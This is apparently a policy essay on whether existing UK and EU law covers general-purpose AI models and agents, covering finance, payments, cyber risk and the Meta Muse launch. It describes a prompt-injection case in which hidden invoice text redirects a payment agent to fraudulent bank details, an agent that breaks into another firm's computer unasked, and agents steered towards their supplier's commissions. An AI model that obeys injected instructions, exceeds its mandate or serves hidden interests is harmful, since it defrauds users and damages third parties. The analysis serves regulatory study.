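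Such advice can cause serious harm. In August 2025, American doctors reported in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* that a 60-year-old man had developed bromide poisoning after replacing table salt with sodium bromide he had bought online. He wanted to remove chloride from his diet and made the switch after consulting ChatGPT. Three months later he arrived at hospital with paranoia, then began to hallucinate, and he stayed for three weeks. The doctors never saw his conversation with the chatbot, so they could not tell exactly what it had advised. When they asked ChatGPT what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning.

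British food law would have been little help to him. OpenAI did not sell him food, and the seller of the sodium bromide presumably did not offer it as a seasoning. The due diligence defence would never have come up, because there was no food business to prosecute.

Food law may or may not cover a chatbot's allergen advice, depending on who runs the chatbot. If a restaurant's own chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a curry contains no nuts, the restaurant is responsible for giving false information about its food. If the customer gets the same answer from a general-purpose chatbot, the restaurant may have done nothing wrong, and the chatbot's provider is not a food business. Foraging is even further from the FSA's reach, because someone who photographs a wild mushroom, asks a chatbot whether it is edible and then eats it has not bought any food.

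## What do the judgments miss about general-purpose models?

Food law is hard to apply to the providers of general-purpose chatbots, and the FDA has a similar difficulty with health chatbots. Sector regulators start from a known kind of business or product, while a general-purpose model is more like an ingredient in thousands of products across every sector. A regulator can be right that banks, hospitals and food businesses must obey the law when they use AI, and still miss problems that begin with the model or its provider.

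### When there is no regulated activity

Financial law applies to a company that carries on a listed activity by way of business, and medical device law applies to a product with a medical purpose. A chatbot may fall outside both, even if its provider isn't trying to evade the law. The provider offers a tool that answers questions, and the user decides to ask about a pension.

Mills considers the activity-based perimeter broadly sound, but his own analysis suggests that it comes under strain earlier than the rules inside it. He compares how British financial rules cope as people hand more of the work to AI. Three of his five stages show the pattern:

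| Rules | AI is a tool | AI recommends, a human decides | AI acts, a human monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | Work effectively | Work effectively | Pressure point |
| Consumer Duty | Work effectively | Work effectively | Pressure point |
| Regulatory perimeter | Works effectively | Emerging pressure point | Possible mismatch with the market |
| Operational resilience | Increasing complexity | Increasing complexity | Possible failure across the system |

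The table's entries are judgments, not measurements. But the middle column describes what people can already do with an ordinary chatbot, so the strain on the regulatory perimeter doesn't depend on AI agents becoming popular.

According to the research for the review, about 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose tools for financial advice. That would be roughly 14 million people, though probably far fewer have risked much money on the answers. Professional Adviser's *AI becomes one of UK's leading 'advisers' with £47.4bn under influence* (2026) reports an industry estimate that 382,000 adults without a financial adviser had used AI to help with decisions about £47.4 billion. That is about £124,000 each, which suggests pensions and investment portfolios more than a choice between savings accounts. The two figures measure different things, and the second comes from an industry that competes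 with chatbots, but neither suggests that the issue is trivial.

Suppose a woman asks whether to put £40,000 into a particular fund. If an authorised adviser recommends it and it is plainly unsuitable, she can complain to the adviser and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service. If the adviser has gone out of business, a compensation scheme may pay. She may have none of these protections if she acts on a chatbot's answer. People's limited awareness of this gap makes it worse, because those who know they lack these protections can give the advice less weight or check it elsewhere.

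The regulatory perimeter may be wider than this suggests. Advising people on the merits of buying a particular investment is a regulated activity, and Mills notes that the tests are the same whatever technology delivers the advice. A provider whose chatbot tells users to buy a named fund might therefore already need authorisation, but the FCA has brought no case that would settle whether it does.

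There is also a good argument for leaving the perimeter where it is. Only about 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice, so for most people the alternative to a chatbot is no advice. Regulated firms told Mills that the rules stop them from offering support as personal as a chatbot's. If the Treasury brought chatbots under the same rules, their providers might make them refuse questions about money, which would leave many users worse off. But the current arrangement gives the most freedom to the companies with the fewest duties, which is hard to defend as a permanent policy.

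Mills asked for a short review of the effect of general-purpose language models outside the regulatory perimeter, according to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026). He did not recommend extending the perimeter now, which seems sensible because nobody has yet measured how often these models' financial advice does harm.

In the meantime, general law fills some of the gap. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for treating consumers unfairly, without first going to court. This power applies whether or not the company carries out a financial activity. Someone who pays for a chatbot also has a contract with its provider, and the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires paid digital content to be of satisfactory quality. Users of a free version mostly lack that right, although they may use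 the same model.

Product liability law, which makes producers compensate people injured by defective products, is less useful to the woman with £40,000. The British statute covers injury and damage to property but not investment losses, and lawyers doubt whether it covers software supplied without a physical product. A new EU directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. It also excludes purely financial losses, so it would do more for someone poisoned by following a chatbot's advice than for her.

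### When the deployer can't see inside

A bank that builds its own lending model can question the people who trained it. If it buys a model, it has the same duties to its customers but must rely on what the provider will tell it.

The best evidence comes from the Bank of England and the FCA's latest survey of financial firms, published in October 2026. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of AI systems they had developed, but only 24% claimed it for systems from other companies. For systems from other companies, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated most important, up from 35% in 2024, so this lack of knowledge extends to important systems.

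Only about 100 firms completed the survey, and their answers were self-reported, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. Managers who say they know their own systems deeply may be overstating their knowledge. But they have no obvious reason to exaggerate their ignorance of other companies' systems, and 54% said they had trouble applying model risk management principles to vendors' models.

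Regulators can fairly reply that a deployer can learn a great deal about a model without looking inside it. A bank can put thousands of realistic questions to a chatbot and grade the answers, and reading about the model's training would not replace that test. But a test can miss things the provider already knows, for instance that the model performs badly in Welsh or that last week's update changed how it handles questions about debt.

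Contracts can oblige the provider to share such information. A well-advised bank would ask for advance notice of updates, the right to stay on an older version while it tests the new one, and the provider's own test results. A large bank might get all three, but a small lender that buys a standard service will probably get the provider's standard terms.

Contracts also determine who pays. Suppose a bank pays a provider £200,000 a year, and the contract limits the provider's liability to one year's fees. A fault in the model leads the bank to treat 5,000 customers badly, and it owes them £600 each, or £3 million in total. The bank recovers £200,000 and bears the other £2.8 million.

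The main advantage of putting the duty on the deployer is that the customers get their money without having to work out which company in the supply chain made the mistake. This is a strong argument that existing law can provide a remedy, but it is less persuasive about prevention. The bank bears most of the cost and so has every reason to investigate, but it may not be able to, because the provider has most of the relevant knowledge. The provider could investigate cheaply but has less reason to, because it risks only £200,000.

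Large customers might correct this by switching providers. That works better if providers compete on how much they disclose, and if a bank can change models without rebuilding the systems around them. For 34% of the firms in the survey, limited transparency was already a major constraint on buying AI, so providers have a commercial reason to disclose more.

### When everyone uses the same model

Regulators usually check firms one at a time. Suppose three banks each use a model that fails on one day in 1,000. If the banks use different models that fail independently, all three models will fail on the same day about once in a billion days. If the banks share a model, its failures will affect all three at once, about every 1,000 days, or roughly three years. Each bank's records would look the same in both cases, with one failure in 1,000 days and a sensible backup plan. But that plan may be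 to send customers to staff or another supplier, which is much harder when the other two banks are doing the same.

An outage is easier to notice than a shared model that leads five lenders to reject the same freelancers. Mills also warns that firms with similar models might all react to the market the same way, and that regulators may have a limited view of how much the industry depends on a few providers.

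In the 2024 survey described in FIN.'s *BoE and FCA report on AI in financial services*, the three largest suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, but only 44% of the model providers. By 2026, according to 凤凰网, the top three held 79% of firms' relationships for cloud services and computing power. Dependence on a few cloud companies is therefore better documented than dependence on a few model providers, though several models may run on one company's cloud.

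British law can deal with this at the supplier, through the Treasury's power to designate critical third parties. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had concluded that firms' own precautions were not enough to deal with suppliers on which much of the industry depends. Parliament responded with this power in 2023, as HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024) explains. It works in three steps:

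1. The Treasury decides that a failure at the supplier could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, after consulting the supplier and the regulators.
2. It makes regulations that name the supplier.
3. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA can then demand information from the company, investigate it, and make and enforce rules for the services in question.

When MPs complained in January 2026, the Treasury had not designated any critical third parties. On 13 July it designated the companies that supply the cloud services of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reports that it designated five more on 17 November: BlackRock, Bloomberg,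 and three suppliers of payment and other financial technology, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3.

None of the nine is primarily an AI developer, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. The position is less clear for Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which sell access to AI models through their clouds, because the regulators oversee only the services that are critical to the financial system. A bank's AI model might therefore run on a designated company's computers without the regulators overseeing the model itself. They could still learn something about it indirectly, since their rules for designated companies cover how a supplier manages changes and its own supply chain.

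The Treasury could designate a model provider now, without a new statute. Mills points out that the regime is technology-neutral, and the UK government set no legal limit on the number of designations. One reason to wait is that firms in the 2026 survey rated only 7% of their AI systems as highly important, down from 16%, although the number of such systems had grown. A model provider that mainly helps staff draft emails doesn't threaten financial stability. But according to Wraight, 40% of the same firms already see their reliance on critical suppliers as a high or severe concern, and 63% expect to within three years.

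The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* tells MPs that a group of industry and public bodies is studying concentration among model providers. If the group finds that banks could not quickly replace a particular model, that would strengthen the case for designation.

Designation would still leave part of the problem unsolved, because the regime is about resilience, meaning whether a service keeps running and recovers from disruption. A popular model going offline would clearly count. If the model stayed online but became slightly worse at judging people with irregular incomes, the regulators would have to argue that this was also a failure of resilience.

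Parliament had to create this power, so the older law was not sufficient for shared suppliers. The Bank had already identified this gap. Parliament passed the new law before most firms depended on general-purpose models, but the Treasury did not use the power until three years later.

### When the hazard belongs to no sector

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first. A criminal with a similar model could attack a bank, a hospital or a water company, even one that had never bought any AI, so the hazard did not arise from anything a regulated firm had done.

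Financial authorities reacted quickly. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said in April that the model posed major cybersecurity risks, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that, at his request, Anthropic agreed to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, on the weaknesses Mythos had found.

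On 15 May the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury said in a joint statement that the most capable AI models could already outperform a skilled practitioner in cyber operations, at much greater speed and lower cost. MLex's *UK financial services firms warned of frontier AI cyber risks* (2026) connects the warning to British tests of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The authorities told firms to make sure their boards understood the risk, fix weaknesses faster, check the software they get from others, and prepare to recover from attacks. They suggested using automated defences because human teams might be too slow.

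The authorities say in a footnote that they did not intend to create new expectations. Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) interprets the text as a signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules. This is good evidence that existing law applies to the problem. Banks already had a duty to withstand cyberattacks, whoever or whatever carried them out, and the authorities could invoke that duty within weeks, whereas a new statute would have taken far longer.

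But every measure in the statement is for the firms that might be attacked, not the company that makes the model. The authorities did not claim any power to make a developer test a model, delay its release or share its findings with them. Bailey got the briefing by asking for it, and Anthropic chose to limit the release. Another developer might have refused the request or released the model to everyone.

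Defending the targets is also expensive when one model threatens all of them. If 500 financial firms each spend £1 million on better defences, the total is £500 million, not counting what hospitals and power stations would need to spend. Some of that spending would be worthwhile anyway, since attackers existed long before Mythos. But precautions by the developer might reduce the risk to every target at once, for a fraction of the cost. No sector regulator is well placed to ask for those precautions, because the FCA's job is to protect users of financial services and the energy regulator's is to protect energy customers.

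Criminal law applies to anyone who uses a model to break into a computer system, but prosecutors have to find the attacker, who may be abroad. A developer that carelessly released a dangerous model might be liable in negligence. The victim would have to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care and that the attack would have failed without the model. The second point would be difficult to prove if the attacker could have used another model instead.

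### What the EU requires of providers

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the model's provider as well. They have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

- Providers must document how they built and tested the model, and give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Most freely available open-source models are exempt from this duty.
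- They must publish a summary of the content they used for training and have a policy for complying with copyright law.
- Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, try to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

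These duties apply whatever the model is used for, so a provider can't avoid them by stating no purpose. They probably help deployers most. A European bank that builds a chatbot on another company's model has a legal basis for expecting information that a British bank has to negotiate for. British firms may benefit too, because a provider that has written the documents for its European customers can easily share them.

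The EU duties do much less for the woman with £40,000. A provider can document a model thoroughly without giving people who follow the model's bad advice an ombudsman to complain to. The AI Act also doesn't stop every bank from choosing the same model. To address that risk, the EU relies on its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which lets financial authorities oversee critical technology suppliers much as the British regime does.

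The EU's rules on systemic risk address models like Mythos. They might have required Anthropic to assess and reduce the danger, which was voluntary in Britain. However, the Commission could not yet enforce the rules when Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. The rules also mainly concern models that a provider puts on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that stays inside the company. And a duty to assess risks leaves much to the provider's judgment, as the Consumer Duty leaves much to a bank's. The Commission has had its powers for only four months, too short a time to show whether the duties prevent harm.

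### The British government qualifies its position

In November 2025 a minister told Parliament that AI was already regulated. Ten months later, under a new prime minister, the government was more cautious. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) reported on 16 September that a government spokesperson said ministers "should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient" as AI improves. Any new measures would be based on evidence and respond to identified risks.

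The government left room for rules on the developers of the most capable models, where sector law is least useful, but it announced no bill and did not say that existing law had already failed. OpenAI had itself supported binding British requirements for the few companies that build such models. A large company may welcome rules that its smaller rivals would find expensive, but OpenAI's support still weakens the objection that any such law would drive developers away.

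Two days earlier, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for a broad AI bill and a single independent oversight body. It argued that the present law is fragmented and deals poorly with risks along the AI supply chain. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, wrote to another committee on 23 September that the government was examining how the regulatory framework needed to respond and was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

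The government's formal reply to the human rights committee on 20 November again emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators. On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told senior MPs that agreement on international principles should come before further national law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) describes his plan for a "Manchester Compact", which G20 members would agree in November 2027. It would cover human oversight, reporting by developers, independent evaluation of risks, and beneficial uses of AI.

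International agreement is attractive because most of the main developers are outside Britain and sell the same models everywhere. A British law could still set conditions for selling a model in Britain, as the EU's does for its own market. Burnham conceded that governments might have to introduce safeguards before the summit, and that a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament would not fully deal with AI. He gave no timetable for an AI bill. If developers keep up the pace Mills recorded, they will release more than 20 further frontier models before the G20 leaders meet.

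## What do the judgments miss about AI agents?

Many laws depend on a person making a decision. A lender has to explain its terms before the borrower signs, and a bank needs its customer's consent before it makes a payment. If an AI agent makes the decision, the borrower may never read the terms and the customer may not know about the payment until later. This can cause problems even if every company involved is regulated.

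Regulators usually say that the company behind the agent is responsible for what the agent does. That is correct, but it doesn't settle what the company should have done, or who pays when an agent follows its instructions and still gets something wrong.

### Five levels of autonomy

Mills describes five levels of autonomy, each named after the role left for the human. For somebody with savings, they might look like this:

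1. *Operator.* She asks an AI tool to summarise an account's terms.
2. *Collaborator.* She and the AI compare savings accounts together.
3. *Consultant.* The AI draws up a plan for switching accounts and asks what she prefers.
4. *Approver.* The AI prepares the transfer, and she authorises it.
5. *Observer.* The AI makes transfers within limits she has set, and she checks the log.

His full ratings of British financial rules cover all five levels. They include the line between regulated advice, which is a personal recommendation, and guidance, which gives people information or narrows their options.

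| Rules | Operator | Collaborator | Consultant | Approver | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | Work | Work | Work | More complex | Pressure point |
| Consumer Duty | Work | Work | Work | More complex | Pressure point |
| Line between advice and guidance | Works | Works | More complex | Pressure point | Possible regulatory arbitrage |
| Regulatory perimeter | Works | More complex | Emerging pressure point | Pressure point | Possible mismatch with the market |
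| Operational resilience | More complex | More complex | More complex | Pressure point | Possible failure across the system |

Four of the five work when AI is only a tool, and two still work when it makes recommendations. None is rated as working at the approver level, even though a human still has to authorise each transaction.

A rule can come under pressure without failing. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a named manager is still accountable for a fully autonomous system, but will find it harder to show meaningful control over it. But Mills also writes that the framework was designed for decisions "made by people, approved by people", and that parts of it will need to change if systems move beyond the fourth level. His verdict that the framework remains sound therefore covers AI that helps people decide but not AI that decides alone.

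The Consumer Duty is harder to apply to an agent that might make thousands of small decisions for one customer. Mills doubts that consent given once, at the start, is enough for all of them, and warns that the losses may come before the customer knows about them. Agents also complicate the distinction between advice and guidance. Regulated firms can now offer "targeted support", meaning suggestions designed for groups of people in similar circumstances, but an agent that has read somebody's bank statements can make far more personal suggestions, whether or not its supplier has a licence.

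American bank regulators have not attempted to fit agents into their guidance on models, which has excluded agentic AI since April 2026.

### Payments that nobody approved

Mills finds that existing payment frameworks "assume human approval" and don't fit payments an agent makes on its own. In his example, a traveller asks an agent to book a train from London to Cardiff that evening. The agent picks the train, checks that the traveller can reach the station in time, and pays.

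British payment law is a little more flexible than his finding suggests. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, from the security think tank RUSI, explains that a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it, but the payer can consent in advance without approving every transaction. Direct debits already work this way, but the customer knows which company will take the money, and a guarantee scheme entitles her to a refund from her bank if the company takes too much. An agent may choose the payee as well as the amount, and no such guarantee covers its mistakes.

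RUSI tests the rules on a tiny business that lets an agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details, and the agent obeys. The owner has two possible ways to get the money back:

- *The payment was unauthorised.* Banks have to refund these promptly. But the owner knowingly gave the agent authority to pay invoices, so the bank can argue that this payment was authorised.
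- *The payment was authorised, but a fraudster tricked the payer.* Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse consumers, charities and very small businesses for this kind of fraud. The rules define it as manipulating, deceiving or persuading "a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived software.

The bank could use one argument against the first claim and the other against the second, and the owner would be left with nothing. An ombudsman or a court might well reject that result. The fraudster was just as dishonest as one who tricks a person, and the reimbursement rules exist to deal with that dishonesty. But banks can reasonably object that if they must refund every payment a tricked agent makes, they will be insuring agents they didn't choose and can't inspect. In October 2026, Jamie Dimon, who runs the American bank JPMorgan, warned customers about "rogue agents" and urged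 them to understand the risk that liability could be transferred.

Mills recommends that the FCA help develop a "trusted agent protocol". An agent would carry proof of who it acts for and what it may do, the customer could set limits and cancel them, and each action would leave a record. The protocol would make it much easier to find out how a loss happened. It could also prevent some losses, for instance by limiting the agent to suppliers whose bank details the owner has checked. But it would not settle who pays when a properly identified agent makes a bad choice within its limits.

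### A savings agent makes a mistake

Suppose a man has £20,000 in savings. He connects an agent to his bank accounts and tells it to find him the best interest rate every Monday. For 11 weeks it moves the money between accounts that allow withdrawals at any time. In the twelfth week it moves everything to an account that pays 4.9% instead of 4.4% but locks the money up for a year.

Three weeks later his roof starts to leak, and he borrows £20,000 for a year at 9%. The loan costs him £1,800 in interest, while the savings earn £980. The agent's attempt to earn an extra £100 has left him about £820 worse off.

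| Question | What is clear | What is not clear |
|---|---|---|
| Did he consent? | Consent in advance can cover a series of payments. | Does "the best interest rate" include locking the money up for a year? |
| Did the supplier need authorisation? | A company that initiates payments from its customers' bank accounts generally does. | Is choosing the savings account part of the regulated service? |
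| Who is liable? | The supplier can't avoid its legal duties by saying that the agent acted alone. | How good does the agent's judgment have to be? |
| How does he get his money back? | He can take an authorised firm to the Financial Ombudsman Service. | Does he have a practical remedy if the supplier is not authorised? |

Neither of the refund rules in the invoice example is likely to help him. The money went to an account in his own name, on the instructions of an agent he had set up, and there was no fraudster. Payment law deals mainly with theft and deception, and this was an ordinary mistake.

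His claim therefore depends on what he told the agent. If he had added "and keep it available", the agent would have exceeded its instructions. Most people wouldn't think to say that, because a human adviser would ask. He would also have been safer if the agent had needed his approval for each transfer, since he might have noticed the words "one-year fixed". But after 11 routine requests he might have tapped "approve" without reading, much as recruiters in the ICO's study approved software's rejections with little scrutiny.

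Recommending an ordinary savings account is generally not regulated in Britain in the way that recommending a particular investment is. The regulated part of the service was therefore the transfer, which worked, while the mistake was in the choice of account. If the supplier is authorised to make payments, the man can argue that the Consumer Duty also covers a choice so closely connected to the payment, and that locking up somebody's only savings is a foreseeable harm. That would be a good argument, but no case has settled it.

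The bank that runs the new account probably did nothing wrong. It stated clearly that the money would be locked up, but only software read the statement. It is unclear what the Consumer Duty's standard of clear communication requires when the customer never sees the page. The old bank may not know that an agent gave the order, for instance if the agent logged in with the man's password. The FCA has asked whether a firm should accept a payment ordered by an agent at all, according to *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026).

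If he paid for the agent, the supplier had to provide the service with reasonable care and skill. If the agent made a mistake like this in one of every 10,000 weekly decisions, a million users would face about 5,200 such mistakes a year and lose roughly £4.3 million. The supplier could argue that many people manage their savings worse than the agent does. The man could reply that a simple rule against locking up all of a customer's money would have prevented his loss. A court would need the agent's records, which the supplier holds, to decide between these arguments.

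An £820 loss is too small to justify hiring a lawyer. If the ombudsman can't take his complaint, he can only go to the small claims court or hope that the CMA notices a pattern. Mills suggests that the FCA ask for direct powers under the consumer law that the CMA now enforces. Those powers would let the FCA act against an unlicensed supplier.

None of this is a reason to keep agents away from savings. Mills reports that £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts in Britain. If agents earned savers an extra two percentage points on that money, they would gain £6 billion a year, far more than the mistakes in this example would cost. But if a million people with £20,000 each relied on the same agent, it could move £20 billion out of one bank in a morning. Even if each transfer were lawful and good for the customer, the combined withdrawals could put the bank in serious trouble within hours.

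### What British regulators said before Muse

Britain began to test its rules on a mass-market agent in November 2026. Preparation had started in March with *The future of agentic AI*, a paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), the joint body of the CMA, the FCA, the ICO and Ofcom. The paper was meant to inform debate and created no new duties. ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, reports the paper's main legal point in *Can AI agents create regulatory compliance risks?* An organisation that deploys an agent remains responsible for complying with the law, however autonomous the agent is.

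Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) picks out more practical points. Agents should keep auditable records and have access only to the data they need. Businesses should tell consumers when they are using an agent, and any human involvement in a significant decision must be real. The man with the savings would benefit from all these measures, especially the records. But the law firm notes that the DRCF's paper doesn't consider contractual issues, and his contract with the supplier may decide whether he gets his money back.

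The DRCF has its own five levels of autonomy, which according to the law firm Ashurst run from "tool" through "assistant", "operator" and "collaborator" to "autonomous actor". These names describe the AI, while Mills's describe the human, so an "operator" is a person using a simple tool in Mills's levels and an AI that completes a whole task in the DRCF's. This is unhelpful for a company trying to work out what regulators expect. In March, the DRCF regarded its top two levels as largely theoretical.

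The CMA published guidance the same month for businesses that use AI agents. It holds that the same consumer law applies to an agent as to any other product or service. On 30 October all four regulators issued a joint statement through the DRCF. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) covers how existing law applies to *personal AI agents*, which consumers authorise to act for them. As in March, the regulators held that autonomy does not reduce a firm's duties.

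On 16 November the DRCF (2026) wrote to the chancellor and other ministers about what regulators expect from firms that bring these agents to market. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the regulators' complaint that engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". This matters because companies generally don't need permission from the CMA or the ICO to launch a consumer product, so if a company chooses not to talk to these regulators, they may first see the product when the public does.

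### The launch of Muse

Meta launched Muse, its personal AI agent, in Britain on 24 November. Muse already had more than 11 million users in the United States and Canada, according to *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026). Three of the four regulators published statements on the day of the launch.

The CMA (2026) reported the most. Meta had told it about the launch several weeks earlier, and after their discussions Meta changed its terms to make them fairer for consumers. The CMA said that an agent's terms should match its marketing and contain no surprises about who is responsible if something goes wrong. It is still reviewing how Muse works in practice and has set up a form where people can report their experiences with agents.

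This is good evidence that consumer law applies to agents, and that a regulator can use it to get changes before anyone is harmed. Changing the terms before launch is much better for users than suing over them afterwards. But the CMA did not say which terms Meta changed, so outsiders can't easily judge how much users gained. Fair terms also don't make an agent better at choosing a savings account.

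The CMA's advice to consumers shows how much still depends on them. The regulator encourages people to check an agent's settings regularly, think about how much autonomy to allow, and perhaps start slowly. The advice is sensible, but the man with the savings could have followed all of it. He understood that the agent would move his money but didn't foresee the kind of account it would choose.

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) concerns the FCA's perimeter, the boundary of what it regulates, and addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The News International's *Meta's Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026) reports that companies must assess whether their agents provide regulated services such as financial promotions, advice or payments. According to Stan, some agents will need authorisation at launch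 and others will come to need it later. Calling a company a technology provider does not change whether authorisation is needed.

That is a clearer answer than the FCA had given about chatbots. An agent that moves money or arranges a loan is doing something the law has long regulated, while it is often debatable whether a chatbot's answer amounts to regulated advice. In this respect, existing law may apply more easily to agents than to the general-purpose models behind them.

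It is hard to notice when an agent starts providing a service that needs authorisation. A supplier can add a payment feature in an overnight update, but applying for authorisation usually takes months. The supplier is supposed to realise that it needs authorisation and apply before releasing the feature. The FCA says it will use its powers against companies that provide regulated services without authorisation, but it has to find them first. Australia's device regulator has much the same problem with medical scribes. The FCA evidently expects to have more to work out, since it also plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms and technology providers, though it has not set a date.

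### Personal data and other people's emails

In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), chief executive Paul Arnold says the regulator told Meta before the launch that users "and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. Including the wider public matters because an agent can also process data about people who don't use it. If a woman lets an agent read her inbox, it also reads what her sister wrote about a medical test. The sister never agreed to the agent's terms and may not know it exists.

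Data protection law exempts people who handle data for purely personal or household reasons, so the woman is probably not breaking it. The exemption does not cover the company that supplies the agent, so the company owes duties to the sister. These include telling her what it does with her data, unless an exception applies, but the company may be able to contact her only through the woman's inbox. The law clearly applies here, but it is much less clear how a supplier could comply in a way that gives the sister real control.

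Meta has agreed to a monitoring and reporting scheme that lets the ICO examine the technology, the user experience and the feedback as Muse develops. This could produce better evidence than regulators have had so far for any judgment that existing law covers AI, because the ICO would observe the product in use from its first day. But the scheme is voluntary, and the ICO did not announce what it would measure or whether it would publish the results. The ICO has also set out initial expectations for consumer agents in general, but other suppliers may not accept similar scrutiny.

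The judgment that existing law covers personal agents is not yet tested. The regulators have a strong case that the law applies to them, and Meta's changes to its terms suggest that large companies accept this. What happens to users over the next year or so should show whether the legal duties prevent or remedy harm. According to the law firm Wiggin, one of the main messages of the regulators' own consultation was that agents are developing faster than methods of checking them, which gives some reason for concern. The DRCF sensibly suggested releasing new capabilities gradually so that they can be monitored, but a suggestion does not give it the power to require this.

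Loosemore's separate criticism is that the government has not published a position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. Consumer regulators say little about an agent that fills in a benefit claim wrongly. The claimant could lose money or be accused of fraud, and there may be no seller to complain about.

### Whose interests does an agent serve?

The savings agent in the example made a mistake while working for the man, but an agent could also be working for somebody else. Suppose a bank pays the agent's supplier £60 for each new customer, and the agent chooses that bank's account at 4.5% over another at 4.7%. The man loses £40 a year on his £20,000. He is unlikely to notice, because he hired the agent so that he wouldn't have to compare accounts.

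Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) warns that suppliers may steer agents towards their own interests in this way, and finds no requirement or standard method for disclosing such conflicts. It proposes a duty of loyalty for consumer agents, particularly in areas like finance and health. A draft American bill, the AI AGENT Act, would impose a similar duty. Senator Warner's office (2026) says in a summary of the bill that an agent with access to a user's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put another person's interests ahead of their own.

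British law already goes some way towards this. An authorised firm must act in good faith towards its customers, and consumer law bans traders from hiding information that people need to make decisions, which would probably include the £60. But disclosure may not help. A sentence about commissions on page nine of the terms won't change what the agent does every Monday, whereas a duty of loyalty would. Such a duty would be harder to apply when the user's interests are unclear, for instance if one account pays slightly more and another is easier to use. Courts have dealt with similar questions about human agents for centuries, so this difficulty doesn't seem decisive.

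### When an agent harms a stranger

Agents can also harm people who have never used them. Suppose an American company tells its agent to collect some data, and the agent, without being asked to, breaks into another company's computer to get it. Lina Khan said in 2023 that there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books, which suggests that the company shouldn't be able to blame the software it released.

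This view has good support. The FTC's power over unfair practices doesn't depend on what a company intended, and in 2015 a federal appeals court confirmed that the agency could use that power against a hotel group with poor computer security. Releasing an AI agent without adequate limits looks similarly careless. The company that suffered the break-in could also sue for negligence.

Criminal law is a worse fit. The main federal computer crime statute generally applies only when someone intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. If no employee wanted or expected the break-in, prosecutors may struggle to show that anyone had the necessary intent. The FTC would have to prove that the practice caused or was likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, which is harder if the victim is a business that lost only some internal files. A negligence claim would depend on what precautions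 were reasonable, and there is little settled practice on agents to judge that by.

The outcome of applying Khan's principle also depends on who applies it, as the FTC's reversal over Rytr showed. Future commissioners could disagree just as much about an agent that broke the law without being told to.

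## Can regulators judge their own rules, and would AI laws do better?

Governments that want to know whether existing law covers AI usually ask the regulators that enforce it. Regulators know the rules better than most outsiders do, and have seen more firms try to get around them. But they are also judging their own work. The main alternative is a law written specifically for AI, and the EU's experience shows that such a law has problems too.

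### Why a regulator may overrate its rules

Ministers tend to ask each regulator about its own field, so even if every answer is accurate, together they can miss problems that lie between fields. On 4 February 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned officials from Ofcom, the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC). According to the transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), the chair asked whether anything could fall through the gaps between them. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom said he could not immediately think of anything, though he mentioned that some activities involving AI chatbots and image generators had been at the edge of the online safety rules or outside them. Later an MP asked who regulates misinformation that is harmful but legal. Breeze said Ofcom has no power over it except where it harms children, and that he knew of no British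 body that does.

Parliament had deliberately left this material out of the Online Safety Act, and Breeze said so openly when asked about it specifically. His answer to the general question had not revealed the gap.

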